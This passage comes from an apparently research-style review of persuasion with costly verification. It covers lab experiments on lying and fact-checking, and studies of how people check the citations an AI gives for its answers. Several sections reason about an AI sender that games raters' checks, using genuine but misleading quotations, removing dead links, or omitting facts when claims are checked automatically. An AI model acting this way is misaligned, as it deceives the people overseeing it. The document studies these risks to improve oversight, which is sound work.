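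The sender can't fully control which quotation the rater checks. If he named only his best one, she would expect it to be sound and would learn more by checking one of the others, so he would not get the 87.5% pass rate that checking the named quotation would produce. Naming two gives her a reason to check where he wants her to. *Checking Cheap Talk* finds that the equilibria in which the seller names more attributes can survive at higher prices, where the buyer needs more convincing.

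### When one check reveals everything

A single check can reveal the whole truth if the sender benefits from each part separately. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, give the example of a programmer who wants a firm to think that the sum of his maths and coding skills is as high as possible. The firm can test only one skill. It asks him to choose the probability of each test and expects him to make the probabilities proportional to his skills.

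Suppose his skills are 0.6 in maths and 0.2 in coding. If he is honest, he asks for the maths test with probability 0.75. Whichever test he takes, the firm can work out the other skill from the ratio and correctly concludes that the total is 0.8. If he pretends his skills are equal, he takes each test half of the time. The firm then thinks the total is 1.2 if it sees a maths score of 0.6, and 0.4 if it sees a coding score of 0.2. The average is still 0.8, so he gains nothing by lying. If he dislikes risk, he strictly prefers to be honest.

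The firm doesn't need to commit to the testing probabilities. It expects to learn the same thing from either test, so it is willing to follow the candidate's choice. It still has a reason to test him after hearing that choice, because it can infer only the ratio of his skills from the probabilities.

The method fails whenever some combination of skills is worth more to the sender than the sum of what each would be worth alone. Carroll and Egorov prove that full learning is then impossible. For example, if a candidate's payoff depends only on his weaker skill, one who is excellent at maths and very bad at coding will claim to be excellent at both unless the firm is certain to test his coding. A candidate with the opposite skills will do the same unless the firm is certain to test his maths, and the firm cannot be certain to test both.

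A rater who approves an answer only if both claims are sound is in this position, so by the L-principle she can't avoid some mistakes. If one sound claim were enough, she could ask the sender which one was sound and check it. A rater who gives points for each sound section could in principle learn everything from one well-chosen check. How much a rater can achieve with a few checks therefore depends partly on how the sender's reward depends on the parts of the answer.

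### Checking only claims of proof

The receiver may also have to decide how strong a claim must be to be worth verifying. In *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé 2026), the sender can investigate as thoroughly as he likes at no cost. He then reports what he found, subject to limits on what he can misreport. The receiver sees neither how he investigated nor what he found.

Suppose the rater can verify the claim that an answer is at least 75% likely to be right. She assumes the probability is exactly 75%, because she knows the sender could secretly settle for evidence that only just supports the claim, and that doing so would let him make the claim more often. He therefore has no reason to investigate further. He gets 40 approvals out of 100, 10 of them wrong. If she can verify only that an answer is at least 50% likely to be right, he gets 60 approvals, 30 of them wrong, just as he would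 with full commitment.

Now suppose she verifies only claims of conclusive proof and treats everything else as mere talk. The sender can then win approval only by finding proof, and he finds it most often by learning the truth about every answer. He gets 30 approvals, all for right answers. Escudé proves that, if the sender would rather the receiver be certain the news is good than keep her initial belief, a verification system guarantees full information exactly when the only good news he can establish is conclusive.

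Verifying more claims can therefore do harm. If the rater also verified claims of 75%, the sender would go back to making them, and wrong approvals would rise from 0 to 10 per 100 answers. By refusing to verify moderately good evidence, the rater removes a form of commitment the sender could have used to persuade her.

If no obtainable evidence amounts to proof, a rater who follows the rule will reject every answer, including the 30 that are right. The rule also cannot guarantee full information when she approves by default, because the sender can then stay silent, as he could with Levkun's fact-checker.

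## Laboratory tests of persuasion with checking

Senders have not lied more in the laboratory when a detector got better at catching them. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, Samad and Rentschler directly tested whether senders offset better detection by lying more. They found that flagging lies helped receivers because senders lied about as often as before. Other experiments suggest that how receivers respond to checks is part of the explanation.

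### Flagging false messages

Samad and Rentschler recruited 240 students at Utah State University and put 60 in each of four treatments, in which a computer flagged 0, 25, 50 or 75% of false messages. The computer drew a ball from an urn that held one red ball and two blue ones. The sender chose how often to report each colour truthfully. The receiver saw that choice, the message and any flag, and then guessed the colour. The receiver earned $2 for a correct guess, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Students kept the same role for 20 paid rounds but were randomly matched with a new partner each round.

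This setup is the same as the rater's problem, with a prior of one third and a red ball in place of a right answer. The receiver sees the sender's strategy, so the sender has the full commitment that the offset requires. Without a detector, the sender's best strategy is to call half of the blue balls red.

With this prior, the sender can completely offset the effect of flagging only up to a flagging rate of 50%, when he is already calling every blue ball red. At 75%, receivers should gain even if he responds perfectly, although Samad and Rentschler describe the theoretical prediction as a complete offset. The table gives the predictions calculated from Min and Ederer's formulas. The last column assumes instead that the sender calls half of the blue balls red at every flagging rate.

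| Lies flagged | Blue balls called red | Red balls called blue | Guesses of red | Receiver's pay per round | Receiver's pay if lying stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 67% | $1.33 | $1.33 |
| 25% | 67% | 0% | 67% | $1.33 | $1.50 |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 67% | $1.33 | $1.67 |
| 75% | 93% | 53% | 53% | $1.60 | $1.83 |

The students' lying did not change meaningfully as flagging increased. The last column is therefore a rough guide to what flagging could be worth to receivers, although it assumes that senders began with the best strategy and that receivers always guessed sensibly. Lying less was expensive for the senders. At a flagging rate of 50%, a sender who called only half of the blue balls red could expect to earn $1.00 a round instead of $1.33.

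Samad and Rentschler consider the result consistent with lying aversion, a dislike of lying for its own sake. The sender in Min and Ederer's model does not mind lying or getting caught. Samad and Rentschler also suggest that senders may be less sophisticated than the theory assumes, or may not expect receivers to reason correctly.

Lying aversion should matter more as detection improves, because each extra lie earns less. In this game, an extra lie earns $2.00 on average without flags, $1.50 at a flagging rate of 25%, $1.00 at 50% and $0.50 at 75%. A student who would not lie for less than $1.20 would lie more often when the rate rose from 0 to 25%, then stop at 50%. If students differ in how much they dislike lying, the average frequency of lying can stay the same even though many students are responding to the detector.

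Even if receivers became gradually more willing to guess red as their posterior rose, instead of switching at one half, the sender would still have an incentive to lie more when the detector flagged lies more often. He would still want the same number of lies to escape the detector. The incentive disappears only if passing the check does not make receivers trust a claim more.

Samad and Rentschler find that receivers guessed red more often when the correct posterior for red was higher, and they take this as a sign of Bayesian reasoning. But they pooled the four treatments, so receivers who reacted to the sender's strategy and to the flags, but did not trust a claim more because it was unflagged, could have produced the same pattern.

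### Deleting false news

A later experiment tested for that extra credit and did not find it. In *Reducing misinformation on social media*, Rentschler and Samad (2026) had 201 students play a game between a sender, representing a media firm, and a receiver, representing a reader. One of two equally likely states was true, and the sender did not know which. The sender bought an accuracy between 50 and 100%, at a price that rose with accuracy from nothing to $10, and a computer produced a true message with that probability. The receiver saw the accuracy and decided whether to affirm the message, which represents sharing an article. Affirming a true message earned her $10 and affirming a false one lost her $10. The sender earned $10 if she affirmed, whether or not the message was true.

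In the fact-checking treatment, the computer deleted a quarter of false messages before the receiver saw them, and the sender had to pay for a new one. A 64% accurate message that passes this filter is as likely to be true as a 70% accurate message without one. A receiver who requires 70% should therefore accept 64% with the filter, and the sender should lower his accuracy until the messages that reach her are only as accurate as they would be without it.

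The students did not do this. Average accuracy was 74.3% without the filter and 75.4% with it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Receivers also did not lower the accuracy they required.

The receivers' behaviour is enough to explain the senders' behaviour. Without the filter, receivers affirmed 12% of messages with 50% accuracy, 44% of those with 60% accuracy and 90% of those with 70% accuracy. After paying for accuracy, a sender could expect $4.00 from choosing 60% and $7.40 from choosing 70%. At 85%, receivers affirmed every message, but the sender kept only $5.10. The average choice of 74% was close to the best one, and stayed so as long as receivers did not change what they required. Lying aversion is a less natural explanation here, since the sender only buys accuracy and the computer produces any falsehood.

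The filter still reduced errors, as the next table shows. In other treatments, two senders competed and the receiver could affirm at most one message.

| Treatment | Average accuracy | Affirmed messages that were false |
|---|---|---|
| One sender | 74.3% | 24.8% |
| One sender, with filter | 75.4% | 18.5% |
| Two senders | 81.1% | 17.6% |
| Two senders, with filter | 78.7% | 15.7% |

Deleting a quarter of the false messages would have lowered the false share from 24.8% to about 20% even if nobody had changed their behaviour. Most of the improvement with one sender therefore came from the deletions. The filter worked like the compulsory audits described earlier, which catch errors without making the sender more honest.

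Competition reduced errors by a similar amount, but by making senders buy more accuracy. Receivers also became more selective when they had two messages to choose from, even when the messages agreed. Rentschler and Samad conclude that fact-checking weakens the effect of competition, because accuracy was lower when they combined the two. The evidence for this is shaky, since they report two different p-values for the comparison, 0.012 and 0.189, and the treatment with both measures had the lowest share of false messages.

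Players met at random and could not build reputations. Rentschler and Samad expect that fact-checking would improve accuracy if readers could remember which firms had published false news.

### Receivers who respond too little

In Zhou's experiment, receivers also responded less than the theory predicts to the sender's degree of commitment, or how firmly he was bound to his plan. Easier verification helped most when commitment was low. Zhou finds the weak response to commitment consistent with base-rate neglect (giving too little weight to the prior) and conservatism (changing one's beliefs too little in response to evidence).

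In the running example without a detector, a sender can persuade the rater only if his commitment binds at least 57% of the time. A rater who pays too little attention to commitment may therefore believe senders she should ignore, or doubt senders who are firmly bound.

According to Zhou, senders generally anticipated what receivers would do and chose the best response. The accuracy choices in the news experiment fit this finding. If it holds more widely, a sender who departs from the theory's predictions may still have understood the game well, including the mistakes that receivers make.

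In theory, commitment should increase the information that reaches the receiver when messages can't be verified, and reduce it when they can, because a committed sender can conceal bad news. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, find that subjects responded in both of these directions. The sizes of the responses matched the theory less well, partly because some senders seemed not to take their own commitment into account.

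Receivers also gained little from choosing which claim to check. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested games based on Glazer and Rubinstein's work, in which only one of the sender's two claims could be checked. Receivers were more likely to see the sender's best evidence when he chose the claim, but their payoffs did not differ significantly from those of receivers who chose for themselves. A rater with time for one check may therefore lose little by letting the sender point her to a source, provided she knows it is the best one he has.

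### Buying information

The flagging and news experiments varied how often an automatic check caught a falsehood. Receivers never decided whether to pay for a check, so these experiments cannot test the argument that the threat of checking restrains senders. If Samad and Rentschler's receivers could have bought a perfect check for $0.50, then in theory the sender should have called only 17% of the blue balls red, instead of 50%, and the receivers should have bought no checks.

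Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, varied the price of information, but their experiment had no sender. The subjects, 156 students in Guatemala and California, guessed whether a jar was red or blue. Each ball drawn from the jar matched the jar's colour with probability 0.6. Subjects saw four balls for free and could buy up to five more. The price per ball was a random number between 0 and 100 points, and a correct guess earned 700 points more than a wrong one.

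The experiment mainly tested whether free information replaces information that people would otherwise buy. This depended on timing and on what subjects already believed. Suppose the free balls so far favour red by two. One more ball cannot change the best guess, so buying only one wastes money. But if two more free balls are coming, a single purchased ball could change the best guess. Subjects in this position bought at least one ball 54% of the time when they expected two more free balls, and 35% of the time when they expected none. Among students who took part in all the treatments, the figures were 41% and 31%. The extra buying did not make their guesses more accurate.

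When the balls seen so far were evenly split, the promise of more free balls had the opposite effect and people bought less. A single ball was already useful to them, and a free one could replace one they would have bought. A sender who wants to discourage research should therefore give his evidence early and make clear that no more is coming, at least when the receiver already leans one way.

A higher price significantly reduced purchases for 70 of the 84 students in California. With the payoffs in this experiment, a risk-neutral person who leans towards red and expects no more free balls should buy only when the price is below about 6 points, which is about 6% of the time. The observed rates were 31% and 35%. Aycinena and colleagues find that risk aversion cannot explain the extra purchases and leave the cause open.

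Excessive checking would undermine the prediction that a sender can prevent checking by making his recommendations just reliable enough. In the running example with a fee of 0.4, a rater who still checked a third of the recommended answers would cut wrong approvals from 20 to about 13 per 100 answers, at no net loss to herself.

People may not be as eager to check real claims as they are to draw balls from a jar. In *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2021) offered US Democrats a newsletter about an economic relief plan and found little overall demand for fact-checking. People may also think they don't need a check. In *Mistakes, Overconfidence, and the Effect of Sharing on Detecting Lies*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) paid participants to tell truthful videos from lies. They failed but were overconfident about their ability. A rater who overestimates how well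 she can spot a wrong answer will check too little, and the sender can then offer her weaker evidence.

### Paying attention to the other player

In models of rational inattention, receivers look harder when they have more reason to be suspicious. Almog and Martin tested this with 238 subjects in Hamburg. A seller knew whether a product was worth 100 points or 50. The buyer saw the price but could learn the value only by adding up 20 numbers. One group of sellers got nothing when a buyer refused, and another got 20 points, which made it less risky to ask a high price for a bad product. Spurlino (2026) contrasts this experiment with his own in *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*.

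Sellers with the safer alternative overcharged more often, and buyers expected them to. Buyers facing these sellers accepted fewer bad products at the high price. They also rejected fewer good ones, so they must have been more attentive, not just refusing more offers. The entropy cost predicts that they would reject more good ones. Under that cost, the beliefs at which a person stops learning do not depend on her initial belief, as with the rater who always stopped at 0.12 or 0.88. Almog and Martin's buyers violated this property, so the entropy calculations in earlier sections are more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size.

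Spurlino finds that people have much more trouble predicting how much someone else will learn. Two players each decided whether to accept a deal that would be good for one of them and bad for the other. Each could find out which by doing a task that demanded attention. A player should be wary when her opponent's task is easy, because a well-informed opponent accepts mainly deals that are bad for the other player. Most subjects ignored the difficulty of their opponent's task, but they adjusted to it when they faced a computer that followed a known strategy, modelled on the average behaviour of earlier subjects.

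To deter checks, a sender in the persuasion models must likewise predict how much the receiver would learn at a given price. Spurlino's players had equal roles and sent no messages, so the result may not carry over exactly. Still, a sender who has to guess a stranger's habits seems likely to misjudge the evidence the receiver needs. A sender with records of thousands of past decisions is closer to the position of the subjects who faced the computer.

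### Misleading without telling a lie

People's apparent dislike of lying may partly reflect a mistaken belief that the truth is more persuasive. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) had senders record true and false video messages about news events. Senders wrongly expected the true ones to be more believable. When they had to persuade someone, most told the truth even if they had an incentive to lie. When they did not have to persuade anyone, most followed the incentive. Senders who saw how often their lies succeeded could correct this mistake, but that experience would not necessarily change a moral objection to lying.

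People also seem to object less to misleading others with true statements than to lying. *Deceptive Communication*, an experimental study of conflicts of interest, finds that senders prefer evasion to direct lies, especially when they can tell part of the truth. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, subjects playing researchers could manipulate which sample they used to win an evaluator's approval. They behaved as the theory predicts and always benefited from being able to do so, while the evaluators departed from the theory. Choosing flattering quotations is more like choosing a sample than telling a lie, so the honesty of Samad and Rentschler's senders gives the rater only limited reassurance.

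Senders do not always have a strong tendency to select facts that suit their views. Ndiaye (2026) asked 1,200 US adults whether to pass on verified immigration statistics to people with inaccurate beliefs. The senders passed them on more than 80% of the time, and were only about 8 percentage points more likely to do so when the facts suited their politics. They had a political preference but were not competing for anyone's approval.

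Senders can also make the truth tedious to read. Spurlino describes an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin in which senders chose how complicated to make their disclosures. Senders chose more complexity than the theory predicts and benefited from it, probably because receivers did not realise that complexity was a bad sign. Requiring senders to give extra details can sometimes help receivers, however. Zhou, in *Essays in Strategic Communication and Information Design*, reports joint work with Collin Raymond on senders with limited memory, who must describe irrelevant attributes along with the one that matters. In theory, having to report more attributes makes misrepresentation harder and improves communication, but in their experiments too much complexity reversed the gains.

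Experienced senders may behave differently from students. Min and Ederer point out that Donald Trump's rate of false claims rose during his first presidency despite more fact-checking, although much else changed over those years. An AI system optimised to win approvals might not share the students' dislike of lying or their misplaced faith in the truth.

Whether such a system would offset better detection depends on the receivers. Suppose it played Samad and Rentschler's game at a flagging rate of 50%. If receivers trusted unflagged claims as much as they should, the system would learn to call every blue ball red and earn $1.33 a round. If they judged each claim only by how often the sender lies, as though there were no detector, they would stop believing the system once it lied about more than half of the blue balls. Its best strategy would be to lie about exactly half, earning $1.00 a round.

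## People checking the evidence an AI gives for its answers

In the laboratory games, a single check could show directly that a message was false. A rater who reads an AI's answer with a quotation beneath it has no such check, but she can find out whether the quotation exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim holds up against the evidence the AI left out. Each step usually takes more work than the one before, and the tools that make checking easier mostly help with the first two.

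### Three checks on a cited answer

None of the earlier models fully fits this rater, because each of her checks resembles a different model. Finding out whether a quotation exists is like Min and Ederer's lie detection, and judging whether it supports the claim means reading the sender's message. Only the third check is independent research of the kind Matysková and Montes describe, so under a fixed fee, only the cost of that check determines the cap on wrong approvals.

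*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system that supported its answers with quotations from web pages found through Google. The software forced each quotation to match its source word for word, so readers did not need to check that it was accurate. Paid raters then judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that all of the answer was true. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of a set of short factual questions and on 67% of a set that called for explanations.

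Raters can find an answer plausible and supported by its quotations even when it is false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite false answers, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. In a separate test, raters saw the same answers next to reference answers instead of quotations, and judged only 22.4% of them truthful. So at least 36.9% of the answers were judged plausible and supported but not truthful.

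In one of these failures, GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters' comments suggest they knew that such claims were not literally true, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. But requiring quotations can also favour a false answer. If no page says that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, a system that must quote something cannot give the true answer with a quotation to support it. Menick and colleagues also warn about cherry-picking, since a study can look convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it.

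A claim can also be true when its citation does not support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) finds that some claims are not supported by the pages an AI cites but are supported by other pages its search returned. A rater who rejected every claim that its citation did not support would wrongly reject some, although claims without support were less factual overall.

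### Why a cheap check may miss most of the errors

Suppose the sender recommends 60 answers out of 100, and 30 of the 60 are wrong, as he would if the rater could not check. Of the 30 wrong answers, 6 rely on invented quotations and 9 on genuine quotations that do not support the claim. The other 15 rely on genuine quotations that do support the claim, but other documents refute it. The table shows what happens if someone makes the same checks on every recommended answer, first with the sender's evidence unchanged and then after he replaces the evidence that the checks would catch.

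| Checks made | Errors caught at first | Wrong approvals at first | Wrong approvals after the sender reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Does the quotation exist? | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Does it exist and support the claim? | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Is the claim true, given the evidence left out? | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the sender can find a genuine but misleading quotation for 30 of the 70 wrong answers. If he can find one for only 20, the first two checks together limit him to 20 wrong approvals. So these two checks are most useful on questions where misleading evidence is scarce.

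Checking that a quotation exists catches a fifth of wrong answers at first and none after the sender reacts. In the earlier calculations, an unreliable check already kept the rate of wrong approvals from falling below a minimum. Here the sender can also raise that minimum by making errors that the check cannot detect. Repeating the check doesn't help, because a genuine quotation passes every time, even if the answer is wrong.

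Automating quick first checks can still free up time for better ones, though perhaps not much. If confirming that a quotation exists takes ten seconds and researching a claim takes ten minutes, automating the first check for all 60 recommended answers saves ten minutes. The rater can then research one more answer, which has a 50% chance of being wrong.

Software already does much of this checking. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) finds that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by AI systems probably never existed. When the models could use a tool that tests links, the share of addresses that failed to open fell below 1%. This shows that an AI can respond to a check that takes little effort, but the tool cannot tell whether the remaining links support the claims. If dead links were a sign of unreliable answers, removing them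 also makes those answers harder for the rater to spot.

Cheap tests catch some kinds of error far more often than others. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a tool that looked only at a reference's DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, caught 57% of the bad references in the easiest of three groups and 12% and 9% in the other two. Rule-based tools cost a fraction of a cent per reference, and language models cost about 100 times as much. *GhostCite* (2026) compares only titles because it is designed to find references that don't exist, so it would pass a real paper cited for something it doesn't say.

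Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder to automate than checking whether its link works. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) treats relevant content as a harder standard to meet than a working link. Its relevance test gives an AI judge at most 5,000 characters of the source, so the judge may miss a qualification further down the page. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports that AI judges asked about relevance often disagree over sources that are on the right topic but factually wrong.

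Even so, this check is getting faster. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that compares the claims in a scientific manuscript with the works they cite. The tool took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, and the median manuscript had about 60 claims, which works out to roughly ten seconds per claim. Most of that time was spent fetching the cited works. Judging whether a manuscript cites the right works would also require searching the literature it leaves out.

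### How often people open the sources

People seldom open the sources an AI cites, even when it takes only one click. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each reply. Each reply had zero, one or five citations. Participants checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 replies that had any, or just under 10%.

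People may rarely check references even when they have to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI systems, without telling them to look at the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but students hovered over them about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. Of these studies, this one is the closest to the rater's task, but it is also the smallest.

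The rate is much lower in everyday searching. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary led to a click on a source the summary cited. The count covers at most three sources per summary, and many of these searches probably involved nothing worth verifying.

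*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports an experiment with news readers in which 14.3% of searches with AI answers led directly to a cited article. Readers with AI answers consumed fewer articles per search than those without, but they searched more, so their total article consumption was 5.9% higher. Opening a cited article is a poor measure of checking, because the reader may simply want the news.

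Self-reported rates of checking are higher. In a survey of people using an AI tool for personnel questions at work, *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) found that 48% said they clicked the sources sometimes or often, and 52% rarely or never. These are shares of people, whereas the other figures are mostly shares of answers or searches. The choice of what to count also affects the figure in Ding and colleagues' data, where 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one.

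In the fixed-fee model, a rater may never check because the threat of checking already protects her. Ding and colleagues' results make this a doubtful explanation of why real users don't check. Some participants saw replies with links taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted these replies less than replies with relevant links, but more than replies with no links. Citations seem to have reassured people whether or not they were evidence for the reply. However, the replies may usually have been right, in which case skipping the check did little harm.

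People check more when an experiment gives them tools for checking. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one of the fact-checking tools provided, but some checked a chatbot's information by asking the same chatbot. Participants mainly looked for agreement between sources. They also agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong.

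### When checking takes less effort

The clearest evidence that effort matters comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Across its five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The studies measured overreliance, which is how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

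Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones, which take the most effort to solve without help. Written directions such as "left, up, right" took more effort to follow, and people who got them accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version.

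Like easier checks, higher stakes reduced overreliance on the AI. In a study with 114 people, participants overrelied less when a correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents than when it earned one cent, as the fixed-fee model predicts.

A maze is an unusually favourable case, however. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, and no evidence outside the maze can change that. Checking whether the evidence supports the answer is therefore the same as checking whether the answer is true, so anything that helps people do one also helps them do the other.

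*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests a task closer to the rater's work. The study gave 162 people short articles about conservation research and AI-generated answers to questions about them. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the question and answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation. The table gives the results per 100 answers, with the numbers of wrong approvals and rejections calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates.

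| Evidence shown | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 71.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7 | 6 | 11 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5 | 18 | 1 |

Showing people the retrieved paragraphs instead of the whole article saved over a quarter of their time, and they caught about as many wrong answers. Showing them the explanation saved more time, but they caught only about 40% of the wrong answers, compared with about 74% with the whole article. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so an employer who looked only at accuracy could miss the large change in the kind of error people made.

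At the study's wage of $12 an hour, the explanation saves about 7 cents of a rater's time per answer compared with the whole article. It also adds about ten wrong approvals per 100 answers. An employer who cared about wrong approvals but no other errors would lose money by using the explanation if each wrong approval cost more than about 70 cents.

The two kinds of help differ much as easier checking and easier reading did in the models. Retrieved paragraphs let people compare the answer with the source. The explanation came from an AI instructed to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. Participants were told that a different AI would check the answer, so they had reason to treat the explanation as a check, but it was closer to a second message from the sender.

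Irons and colleagues found that the type of evidence mattered most for answers that summarised or combined several points. For these answers, people were significantly less accurate with the explanation than with the whole article. Accuracy also seemed lower with the retrieved paragraphs, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The three retrieved paragraphs may omit something that a summary needs.

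This experiment has two limits as a guide to rating. It excluded articles on which participants appeared not to have used the evidence, so it measures how well people check but provides little information about whether they bother to. It also counted an answer as right if it agreed with the article, so participants never had to look for evidence that the article left out.

Highlighting has also saved time without making people good at catching errors. *HoT* (2025) tested having an AI highlight the facts from the question that it uses in its reasoning. On arithmetic and reading problems, the highlights cut checking time by nearly a quarter, to about 47 seconds. With highlights, people recognized 84% of the right answers as right but only 55% of the wrong ones as wrong, which is little better than guessing.

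More detailed evidence can lower people's trust in an AI's answers without changing what they do with them. *PaperTrail* (2026) gave 26 researchers a tool that matched each claim in an AI's answer with evidence from the source papers. They trusted the answers less than when they had ordinary citations, but edited them about as much. They valued the idea of checking each claim, but time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface made it harder to do. A search found no study that gave raters different time limits, so it is hard to say how much time pressure alone mattered.

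Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review similar research and distinguish between doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it, which studies often confuse. Nearly all the studies they review measure reliance, but few measure verification directly. Lower reliance does not show that people checked the answers, since they can also reject answers out of general distrust. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources reduce reliance on wrong answers by making verification easier, while an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

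### An AI that responds to the checks

A search found no experiment that varies how hard it is for people to check an AI's answers and lets the AI adapt to the change. In the maze and article studies, the answers and their error rates were fixed in advance. These studies can show how raters respond when checking is easier, but the theories disagree mainly about how the sender, here the AI, responds.

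*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who learn from one another whether to verify an AI's work. Making verification easier did not lower their regret, the model's measure of their losses from overreliance. This simulation, too, kept the AI's quality fixed, so it does not test whether an AI would give worse evidence when checking is easier, and such a change cannot explain the result.

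The closest study, *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), uses AI models in place of people. One model, the sender, describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and another, the receiver, tries to work out the facts. The sender knows which facts the receiver can check, what the checks cost and how many the receiver can make. The smaller version has 12 facts, six of them checkable, and allows the receiver two to four checks.

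Mahmud and colleagues then changed the rules for one pair of models. When the receiver could not check claims and the sender could make them at no cost, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about any fact the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing facts but left more of them out. The receiver's estimates were still most accurate under this rule, so the automatic checks helped despite the omissions. They covered only the facts the sender mentioned, much as a rater's check on a quotation covers only the passage the AI chose to quote.
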